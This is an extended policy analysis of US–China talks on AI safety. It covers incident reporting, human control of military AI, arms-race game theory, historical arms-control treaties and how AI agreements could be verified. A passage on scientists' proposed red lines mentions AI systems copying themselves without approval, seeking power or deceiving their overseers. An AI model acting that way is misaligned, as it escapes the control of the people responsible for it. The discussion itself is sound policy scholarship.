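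A warning is much more convincing if it arrives before the Chinese have noticed anything, because an attacker who sent one would give up surprise. If eight in ten innocent governments would send such a warning and only one in ten guilty ones would, the estimated chance of guilt falls to 11 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the channel would probably work best if each government had to report serious incidents quickly.

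Bessent has come close to this idea. According to EconoTimes, he said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. That would allow warnings but not require them. A government can also only warn about incidents it knows of, so companies would have to tell their own governments first. The callers might also have to share records of what the agent did, which could reveal how capable the model was or which flaws it had found. Without some agreement on these points, the new channel could end up like the defence hotline, where calls went unanswered.

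### Was there a second exchange in November?

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on United States–China Relations that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times, he expected the two sides to exchange good methods for evaluating and testing advanced models before release. He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

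Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but by early December neither government appeared to have announced a separate session for officials or experts, or published any testing methods. If the presidents' conversation was the promised exchange, the dialogue so far has been part of a trade meeting and part of a summit.

### Humans in military decisions

Bessent gave the only detailed account of what the two presidents agreed about military AI in Shenzhen. He told CNBC on 20 November that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said that both sides agreed to launch "no major military operation" without a human involved. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (The Straits Times) and *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should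 Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) both quote all three versions.

A rule about any military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target, but a rule about launching major operations would allow a general to approve an attack and leave every later choice of target to machines. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether a commander has to confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole. The American government has not answered it. It is equally unclear whether "major" includes a cyberattack that shuts down a port but kills nobody.

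The Chinese account is more general. According to Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz notes that the Chinese foreign ministry did not mention specific limits on military systems. No official American text specifies such limits either. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the understanding did not appear in any written statement after the talks, and the White House had not answered The Epoch Times by the time Frudd's article went to press.

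Trump, Xi and Putin did sign a declaration in Shenzhen the same day, in which they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. So the leaders were able to agree on a written statement about weapons when all of them wanted one.

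The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima statement, but it is much weaker evidence of a Chinese commitment. Both governments put the same point in writing in 2024, while the 2026 understanding rests on a description by one American official, Bessent, of a point that does not appear in China's readout. The public record is consistent with Xi having agreed to it in the meeting but preferring to keep it unwritten, and also with Bessent having interpreted a general remark about human control as a promise about war.

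Even a written promise would be hard to put into practice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He agreed that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless both sides defined which decisions had to stay in human hands. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target takes part in the decision but may add no judgement to it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

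On 30 September, five days after Xi's state visit ended, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. The command could keep humans in charge of its weapons, so it doesn't contradict the later understanding. In June, Senator Mark Kelly had introduced two bills intended to preserve human judgement and accountability as the military adopts AI, but Congress had passed neither when Frudd wrote.

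### Preparations for Miami

Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December, at Trump's resort near Miami. American officials had cut the summit's wider agenda and saw it as a backdrop for a meeting with Xi (Patrick, 2026, *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*). About two weeks before the summit, Trump told Fox News that Xi would come (AiF, 2026, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*). On 4 December he told reporters that China would be represented in some form but did not name anyone (*Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația*, 2026).

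The German financial article *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026) lists AI regulation, trade and Taiwan among the topics and mentions tariffs as a possible result. It does not identify any draft text on AI. Officials could discuss the incident channel, the testing methods and the "joint guardrails" that Trump has announced, and they could define the channel without addressing the harder questions about the pace of AI development.

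### What are the talks for?

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical best practices, without negotiation. They would limit it to risks both countries share, such as cyberattacks, the misuse of AI to make weapons, and systems that fail in unexpected ways. They would keep export controls, rules on open models, and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. They also want each country to send both senior officials and technical experts.

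The case for this approach is that neither side has to give anything up. If an American tester shows a Chinese tester how to check whether a model will help someone make a pathogen, both countries become safer, and neither can gain by cheating because the agreement requires nothing of them. Such an exchange could also continue if the balance of power changed.

But sharing testing methods can do harm. A good test of whether a model can break into a bank also helps anyone training a model to do it. Test results could also show each side where the other stands, which in the race models can either calm or intensify a race. And Beijing may lose interest in a dialogue that excludes its main complaint, chip controls. Chinese officials objected to them in Geneva and again in November 2026, after the new American rule on overseas data centres.

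Other people expect more from the talks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, sees them mainly as crisis management, while Chris McGuire, a former White House official, sees them in terms of mutual constraints. If the aim is crisis management, the incident channel comes first. It needs named contacts, telephone numbers and practice, and a rival can benefit from it without trusting anyone's long-term intentions. Mutual constraints would require each country to give up something it could otherwise do with AI. Of these purposes, this is the only one that could directly slow a race, and the only one that requires each side to know whether the other is keeping its word.

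Several Chinese scholars distrust the American aim of cooperating on safety while staying ahead. Cui Fan, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thinks Washington wants to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage, according to Global Times. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization argued after the Shenzhen meeting that the United States needed to deal with the "negative factors" it had introduced, meaning the chip rule. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), a commentary from Fudan University, is more hopeful and says the May summit made the handling of AI issues more pragmatic.

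Writing on 12 May, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that the idea of an AI race hides how closely the two countries' AI industries depend on each other, discourages safety work and increases mistrust, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. She also warned that one country might mistake a malfunction in another's AI for a deliberate attack.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether governments can separate safety from competition. Bessent thinks they can, and said that keeping a human involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition". Some rules can be separated from competition, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, because neither side would give up much by accepting it. This is harder for a rule that slows down a drone force, since the side with faster machines would lose more, and impossible for a limit on how capable models may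 become.

### Scientists and former officials

Unofficial dialogues began well before the official one. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, where Xiao is deputy director, have brought together former officials and scholars to discuss AI and national security. Scientists have their own series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which started in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao proposed red lines under which no AI system would copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power unduly, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or deceive the people responsible for it.

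None of the official texts contains these red lines. The closest match is Bessent's concern about uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks, which also resembles Xiao's warnings in May about non-state attackers and misunderstood malfunctions. Officials may have picked up these ideas from people who attended the dialogues, or just as easily from watching what new models could do.

Participants in an unofficial US–China dialogue agreed in October 2025 that AI creates systemic risks no country can address alone. Their consensus text, published by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), also recommended high-level negotiations involving experts on trade disputes. Seven months later the presidents agreed to an AI dialogue, which trade officials ended up running. Bessent explained its purpose at a National Committee event. The people involved clearly know one another, but it is again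 unclear whether the text influenced either president.

Xi's call for AI to remain under human control is easier to trace. It appeared in China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, before the Geneva talks and before the scientists proposed their red lines in Beijing. When Xi repeated it at the White House and in Shenzhen, he was restating an existing Chinese position, so the talks did not produce it.

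### Have the talks slowed anyone down?

The talks have produced promises and procedures, but no public example of reduced racing. In such a case, a company or government would delay a model, test it for longer or accept a limit because it had become less afraid of the other country.

| Meeting | What changed | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Officials discussed AI formally for the first time | Chip controls; no joint text |
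| Lima, November 2024 | China joined a statement on human control of nuclear use | Other military uses of AI; no way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Leaders agreed to a new dialogue, by China's account | Trump still called AI a race |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | One exchange took place; both sides promised an incident channel | No definition of an incident; no limit on development |
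| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent reported an understanding on military decisions | No written text; the chip rule stayed in force |

Both governments' public statements support continued AI development. Before Xi's visit in September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed, according to AFP. In Shenzhen, he told the APEC summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that would control or stifle the technology. After the trip, Bessent said "we must stay ahead" in the AI race and argued that American laboratories had to continue working at the frontier to defend the country against Chinese models. Chinese officials have talked more about safety, but alongside development. In a May statement, Guo called for the two countries to promote AI and improve its governance, but did not mention restraint.

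Both governments have also kept competing. Washington issued its rule on overseas chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 30 November, 11 days after the meeting, Beijing announced export controls on certain walking and wheeled-leg robots and their key parts and software, which take effect on 29 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* reports that Reuters expects restrictions on selected AI and biotechnology products to follow. Each measure affects the other side's access to technology and leaves the government that imposed it free to develop its own.

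On 3 December, American officials met six companies that had signed a voluntary AI accord with the Trump administration. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If they follow through, they may work more carefully than they otherwise would. But the White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not link these deadlines to China or make them depend on what Chinese companies do, so the accord is poor evidence that diplomacy has eased the race.

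Talks could still have a small effect even if they don't produce any limits on AI. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, a leader ahead by 0.3 would raise its safety level from 0.5 to 0.6 if talks reduced enmity from 0.6 to 0.5. But nobody can measure enmity between Washington and Beijing this precisely. Trump's comment on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins" also suggests that he still thinks losing would be very bad.

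It is fair to credit the talks with China's written agreement on nuclear decisions, the existence of a dialogue, and the promise of an incident channel. The Shenzhen understanding would belong on this list if Beijing confirmed it. Each came directly out of a meeting between the two countries, and none required either country to develop AI more slowly.

In May Trump thought competition made guardrails difficult, but on 20 November he announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". Xi may have helped to persuade him, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he was also under pressure at home. A growing number of technical outages had led him to replace the White House cyber director, and midterm voters in both parties had turned against unlimited growth in data centres. He did not say what the guardrails would contain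 or when the two governments would negotiate them. He later told Fox News that he wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

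## When have talks and limits slowed an arms race between rivals?

Talks can slow an arms race only if each side would hold back once it trusted the other to do the same. Whether a state would hold back depends on what it would gain by racing alone, as a simple game can show.

### The pacing game

Suppose two governments each choose whether to pace or race in AI. The table gives the value of each outcome to either government, based on its own choice and its rival's.

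| Own choice | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

As in Rousseau's stag hunt, both governments do best if both hold back. Holding back is worth 4 to a government if its rival also holds back and 0 if the rival races, while racing is worth 3 and 2 in those cases. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 4q on average and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or q + 2. Holding back is therefore better when q is above 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, because racing is worth 2.6 and holding back only 2.4, but at 70 per cent it will hold back. So a little reassurance can stop a race when a government's estimate is just below 2/3.

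If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 3q + 2, which is more than 4q however likely the rival is to pace. Both governments would still prefer both pacing (4 each) to both racing (2 each), but even a government that is certain its rival will pace does better by racing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talk alone can't help, so the two sides need an agreement that makes racing alone less rewarding, for instance because the other side would find out and respond.

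### Why promises are not enough

Cheap talk is the usual name for messages that carry no penalty for bluffing, like those in Fearon's model. They may not help even in the first game. A government that plans to race gets 3 if its rival paces and 2 if its rival races, so it will promise whatever encourages the rival to pace. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this argument in 1990. But people are more trusting than his argument implies. When Gary Charness tested a similar game on students in 2000, they cooperated much more often if one of them could send a message first. Governments may be less trusting than the students, because they have far more to lose.

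A government may also not know which game its rival is playing. Suppose there is an even chance that the rival would get 5 by racing alone. Such a rival will certainly race, so the chance that the rival paces is at most one half, and the government should race too. Two governments that were both willing to pace can end up racing because neither can rule out that the other is certain to race.

Andrew Kydd argued in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that states can solve this problem by reassuring each other with gestures that would be too damaging for a state planning to exploit its rival. Such a gesture has to hurt an exploitative state more than a trustworthy one. In the example, being trusted raises a trustworthy state's payoff from 2 to 4 and an exploitative state's from 2 to 5, so a gesture that reduced both payoffs equally would appeal more to the exploitative state.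 Giving up weapons that are useful mainly for a surprise attack might reduce the payoff by 1 for a state with no plans to attack and by 4 for a state planning to attack, so only the first would do it.

Kydd's main example was Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its armed forces by 500,000 troops and withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with equipment for assault river crossings. Western officials who had doubted his speeches found this harder to dismiss.

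Which game two states are in depends on what each would do if it were sure the other would hold back. States that would race and states that would hold back both claim to want restraint, so their statements are weak evidence. Better evidence is how a state behaved when it was ahead and unthreatened, and whether it accepts checks on itself. The evidence on AI is mixed. Trump's remark that "whoever wins SI wins" implies that a country racing alone would gain a great deal. China's open release of its best models suggests the opposite, though a country that is behind also gives away less by publishing.

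### Battleships, 1922 to 1936

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is the best early example of a limit that worked for a while. The United States, Britain and Japan had begun building battleships that none of them could easily afford. They agreed to hold their total battleship tonnage to a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. They also capped the size of each ship and its guns, stopped most new construction for ten years, and scrapped or cancelled dozens of ships. Japan accepted a smaller share than the United States and Britain partly because they promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific.

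The treaty had no inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019) show in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the powers relied on spies and newspapers, because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open. The British Admiralty was confident it would soon hear of any new one. But it was easier to count ships than to learn their size. After the treaty lapsed, Japan built the giant battleship *Yamato* behind screens, and American intelligence underestimated its size and guns.

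The powers spent less on large warships for more than a decade, but they kept arming in other ways. The Washington treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so navies built more of them, up to the maximum size. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Many Japanese officers resented their country's smaller share, and they gained influence after the army seized Manchuria in 1931. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

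### A hotline and rules for ships

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a teleprinter hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, when urgent messages had taken hours to arrive. During the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that Israel had attacked an American ship by mistake, and that the American carrier aircraft that had taken off towards the fighting were going to investigate.

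The hotline did not limit any weapons, so neither side had anything to verify, and the arms race continued. The Soviet Union had about a hundred intercontinental missiles in 1963 and about 1,500 by 1972.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 addressed dangerous encounters between American and Soviet ships, which had been shadowing each other at close range, aiming guns and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of one another, banned simulated attacks, and set up signals for warning of dangerous manoeuvres. Each navy could see whether the other complied, and officers met every year to review complaints. Sean Lynn-Jones concluded in *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985) that serious incidents had become less common.

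The agreement did not stop the Soviet navy from growing or prevent deliberate collisions. In February 1988, Soviet warships bumped two American ships in the Black Sea to protest their passage through waters that Moscow claimed. Still, both the hotline and the sea agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, probably because they required so little of either side. The 1998 maritime agreement between the United States and China copied only the sea agreement's meetings.

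### Missiles and missile defences

In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on strategic weapons. SALT I, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years at about 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each side two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors at each. The limit was later reduced to one site. The treaty restricted defences on the reasoning that a country facing good ones would build more missiles to get through them.

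Both sides used satellites to check compliance and promised not to interfere with each other's. A similar American proposal for a freeze had failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman attribute the later success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, instead attribute it to a change in how the Soviet Union deployed its missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch pads for its space programme and its weapons, so the Americans wanted inspectors on the ground. By the early 1970s it kept military missiles in underground silos and launched larger civilian rockets from well-known sites. American intelligence had identified the main Soviet launch sites by 1962 but could not tell their civilian uses from their military ones, so better pictures would probably not have been enough without this change.

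SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. Both countries put several warheads on each missile, and the number they could deliver roughly doubled within a decade. The agreement expired in 1977, though both sides kept to its limits for years afterwards. The ABM Treaty did stop a race in missile defences. The Americans opened their one permitted site in 1975 and closed it within months, while the Soviets kept a small system around Moscow. The treaty lasted until 2002, when President George W. Bush withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea. By then Russia was too weak to retaliate strongly.

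A government can sign a limit and still be competing. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that negotiators pursue disarmament, stability and advantage, and that Nixon's ABM policy combined all three. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that the superpowers used arms control to protect their joint dominance, because both worried that challenges to it could raise the risk of war between them. This fits the structural explanation of peace fairly well, since the two strongest states made rules that suited them both. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, writes that such treaties arguably kept the nuclear race from getting worse. The ABM Treaty is good evidence for that view, and much stronger evidence than SALT I.

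### The treaty that destroyed missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further and banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Satellites could not monitor the ban because the missiles were small and moved on trucks, often at night.

American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials then realised that they could not accept their own proposal, because it would have let Soviet inspectors into the most sensitive American factories. According to Coe and Vaynman, the two sides solved this by stationing inspectors at only one production plant on each side, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.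 Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty required, and the two sides then relied on intelligence.

Military spending also fell in both countries after 1987, but the end of the Cold War accounts for most of that. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew. Washington had publicly accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of missiles in the same range. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is usually slow to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between the accusation and the withdrawal give this argument some support.

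### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Many of them worked for an organisation that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected the truth but did not learn the scale of the programme until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992.

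The two governments seem to have had different incentives. Washington ended its germ weapons programme without waiting for Moscow, which suggests that it saw little to gain from racing alone. Moscow sped up after its rival had stopped, as a state would if it most wanted to race alone. But some Soviet scientists wrongly believed that the Americans were cheating too, and so thought they were still in a race. Inspections might have corrected that mistake, or at least made the Soviet programme harder to hide. The Biological Weapons Convention remains in force without inspectors. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add them, partly to protect the secrets of its drug companies and its defences against germ warfare.

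### New START

New START was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It took effect in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory, and the two exchanged data on their forces. Both met the limits by the 2018 deadline. They also spent heavily on newer weapons, which the treaty allowed within those limits.

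Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In February 2021 the two countries extended the treaty for five years, the only extension it allowed. Two years later Russia suspended its participation. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia* (2026) attributes the suspension to problems with how the treaty was being carried out. American support for Ukraine was clearly part of the background.

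Putin offered in September 2025 to keep observing New START's main limits for another year. Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*). Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century (PBS, 2026, *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*). Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did.

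The Trump administration gave several reasons for letting New START expire. Trump called the treaty "badly negotiated" and said Russia was violating it, according to DW. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official in charge of arms control, objected that it left out Russia's larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said real arms control was now impossible without China, according to Kimball's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* (2026). Perry World House counts the war in Ukraine and American worry about China's build-up among the main obstacles to an extension. China's growing arsenal thus helped end a treaty between the United States and Russia, although China had only about a sixth as many warheads as the United States.

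### When inspectors see too much

Arms races are expensive, so we would expect rivals to have agreed to more limits than they have. The usual explanation for why they haven't is that each fears the other will cheat. Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove it is not cheating can let inspectors in. They think agreements are rare because an inspector close enough to catch cheating may also find weaknesses to attack.

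A workable deal therefore needs inspections that reveal enough to deter cheating but not so much that they endanger the inspected state. Suppose a secret weapons programme is worth 6 points to a state, and getting caught would lose it 10. Inspectors then need at least a 60 per cent chance of catching it, or the state will gain by cheating. Now suppose that for anything better than a 40 per cent chance, inspectors would have to see so much of the country's defences that the inspectors' own government would be tempted to attack or build up its forces. No level of inspection then meets both requirements, so no deal is possible. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

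In their model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal nothing else of military value, however great the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the other side would detect a violation at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. This partly answers Mearsheimer's argument that the danger of a rival cheating makes arms deals too risky. But the answer holds only if perfect monitoring is possible, and the model also assumes that monitoring never raises a false alarm.

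Iraq is the clearest case. Saddam Hussein had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams. To prove that Iraq had no weapons, inspectors had to search the palaces where he lived and question the office that guarded him, which had also hidden the weapons. American officials took his resistance as a sign that he still had weapons.

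In the early 1930s Britain resisted inspections of its army and air force because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. Officials feared that France would stop trusting Britain's promise to defend it if inspectors discovered "the bareness of the cupboard". The naval treaties avoided this problem because they needed no inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman note that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arms spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the cases were important, but it doesn't show that the trade-off caused that much spending. Their account of the INF Treaty suggests that politics affects how dangerous inspections look. Soviet leaders dropped their objections to inspections largely because they decided that their generals had been hiding waste and incompetence rather than protecting military strength.

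### Weapons that look like ordinary products

Vaynman and Volpe use the same trade-off to explain why some technologies are harder to control than others. They consider how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. The first depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Inspectors have to look more closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and close inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the agreement when the technology is widely used.

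They sorted 24 military technologies from the past few centuries on these two dimensions. Some appear more than once because they changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses across the forces and economy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreed limits | Warships and aircraft: limits checked by spying or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear fuel and bomb material: limits with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, drones, satellites since 1970: almost no limits |

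"Dual Use Deception" describes a "dead zone" for arms control, which covers technologies that are widely used by both militaries and civilians and whose military uses are hard to tell from civilian ones. Satellites entered it during the 1970s, as they became useful for everything from guiding weapons to routing cargo ships. The superpowers then tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons and failed each time. Any spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The Soviets wanted the limits to cover the American Space Shuttle, which the Americans considered a civilian vehicle, and neither side found a safe way to prove what its own spacecraft were for. The only agreement on a technology in the dead zone was the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Soviet Union broke it on a huge scale.

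Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the dead zone too, and expect attempts to control it to fail. The same model can plan deliveries or help plan air strikes, and an inspector can't tell which by looking at the building that houses it. Examining the model itself might reveal its use, but would also expose commercial secrets and perhaps how to defeat the military systems that rely on it. Armies and companies are also building AI into so many products that one inspection could reveal a great deal.

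The placement seems right for most military uses of AI, but the prediction of failure is less well supported. Their data covered only weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They describe AI as a technology that merely improves other weapons, and they left such technologies out of the data, so their prediction extends a pattern beyond the cases that established it.

Pacing also avoids part of the problem. A government checking a ban on military AI has to know what each model is for, but a limit on all the most capable models would apply whatever their purpose. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the years between the world wars, when the powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to distinguish a tractor factory from a tank factory. Violations would have been easier to spot, but no country would have given up cars and lorries to stop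 tanks. A limit on frontier AI would require giving up less, because people could keep using existing models. Each country would still give up whatever the next models could do for medicine, industry and research, and someone would have to find a way to check compliance.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could regulate how others use a technology instead of whether they have it. The Incidents at Sea Agreement did this for warships. But under such rules, a government learns of a violation only after the harm has begun.

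### Why China declines nuclear limits

China's attitude to nuclear arms control is the best available guide to how it might treat limits in a field where it is behind. Beijing has long refused to negotiate limits on its arsenal until the United States and Russia make deep cuts, because their arsenals are much larger. On 6 February 2026, the day after New START expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said China would not join disarmament talks "at this stage". He repeated that the two larger nuclear powers had "special and primary responsibilities", according to Liang.

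A weaker state has good reasons for this position. Equal limits at today's American level would mean little to China, while a freeze at present levels would make its inferiority permanent, much as the 5:5:3 ratio did for Japan. The transparency–security trade-off is also especially severe for China. Inspections would be riskier for China than for the United States because China has relied on hiding its smaller force so that some of it would survive a first strike. Revealing where the missiles are could make that force useless.

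Beijing is more willing to discuss reducing the risk of nuclear war. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that China's 2025 white paper on arms control accepts the idea but proposes that all five permanent members of the UN Security Council promise not to use nuclear weapons first. Critics consider such a promise unenforceable. China has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it voluntarily warned the United States before testing missiles in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. But it suspended nuclear talks with Washington after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms sales to Taiwan.

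There were some signs of progress on nuclear arms control in Shenzhen. Arms Control Today's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that, according to Trump, the Chinese told him they would stop building weapons if the United States gave up 2,000 of its own. That would leave the United States with about 1,700, still nearly three times as many as China has. Trump called it "a hard thing to do". Xi's published remarks did not repeat the demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, but it is too early to treat that omission as a change of policy. Arms Control Today's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) points out that the three countries, along with Britain and France, already belong to a nuclear dialogue that has met since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

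The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the United States, Russia and China could voluntarily observe New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. China could accept that easily, since it would be unlikely to reach the limit even if it loaded every launcher it has. But this would be what Downs, Rocke and Barsoom call a shallow agreement, one that requires little change from what states would have done anyway.

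China might object to AI limits for the same reasons, since a freeze now would preserve an American lead of seven to nine months. As in its nuclear position, Beijing might ask Washington to move first, in this case by lifting its chip controls. But a state that is behind can also want a limit if it expects to fall further behind without one. Soviet leaders were at first reluctant to restrict missile defences, but came to accept the idea partly because they feared American technology. If Beijing concluded that the November chip rule would widen the gap, a limit on frontier AI might look more attractive to it and less attractive to Washington.

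### Confidence-building measures for AI

Confidence-building measures, such as the hotline, are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate, without limiting what either may build. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) places the AI dialogue and the planned incident channel in this category. She argues that they could make an accident or a misunderstanding less likely to grow into a conflict, but that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain either side's innovation or change the balance of AI power, and they include no means of verification or enforcement. She was writing two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting, but nothing the two governments have published since then contradicts her.

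She thinks both countries face the same conflict of aims. They expect AI to give their armed forces important advantages, from analysing intelligence to choosing targets, but worry about how it could affect decisions about nuclear weapons. China recognised in a 2021 position paper that military AI could lead to miscalculation and escalation. Its leaders also see AI as a possible threat to the Communist Party's hold on power, a concern Washington does not share.

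Perry World House is cautiously optimistic about measures that deal with AI and nuclear weapons together. It argues that the speed of AI progress matters less than people think, because armed forces take years to adopt new technology. It also argues that governments can refer to companies' testing standards without revealing secrets, because those standards are already partly public. The first argument holds for nuclear command systems, which change slowly, but not for an AI agent that a company can release worldwide in a day.

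The Cold War offers some guidance on such measures, but Lonergan warns that both the politics and the technology are different this time. The 1972 agreement on ships dealt with incidents such as near-collisions, in which both captains knew what had happened and which navy the other belonged to. But a government whose networks have been damaged by an AI agent may not know who was running it, or even that an agent was involved.

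## How could an agreement on AI be verified?

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, argued in September 2026 that the United States had been able to check on the Soviet Union in the Cold War but could not check whether China was keeping any promise about AI. "We don't have trust and we can't verify," he told Fox News, according to the Associated Press's *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). Whether he is right depends on what the two sides promise, because breaking some promises would leave much more evidence than breaking others.

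### What would each side have to observe?

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how the two governments could turn goals such as "AI should stay under human control" into claims that somebody could show to be false. An example of such a claim is "No company in this country trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations last year." The Safe AI Forum published the paper on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, and its authors include Chinese, American and European researchers.

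| Promise | What the other side would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Report serious AI incidents | That an incident happened, and that the government knew about it |
| Test models before release | Which model the company tested, how it did, and whether the company released the same one |
| Cap the size of training runs | Every large computing site, and how much computing each run used |
| Pause frontier training | The same sites, and whether their chips are training new models or running old ones |
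| Keep humans in control of weapons | What the software in each weapon does during a war |

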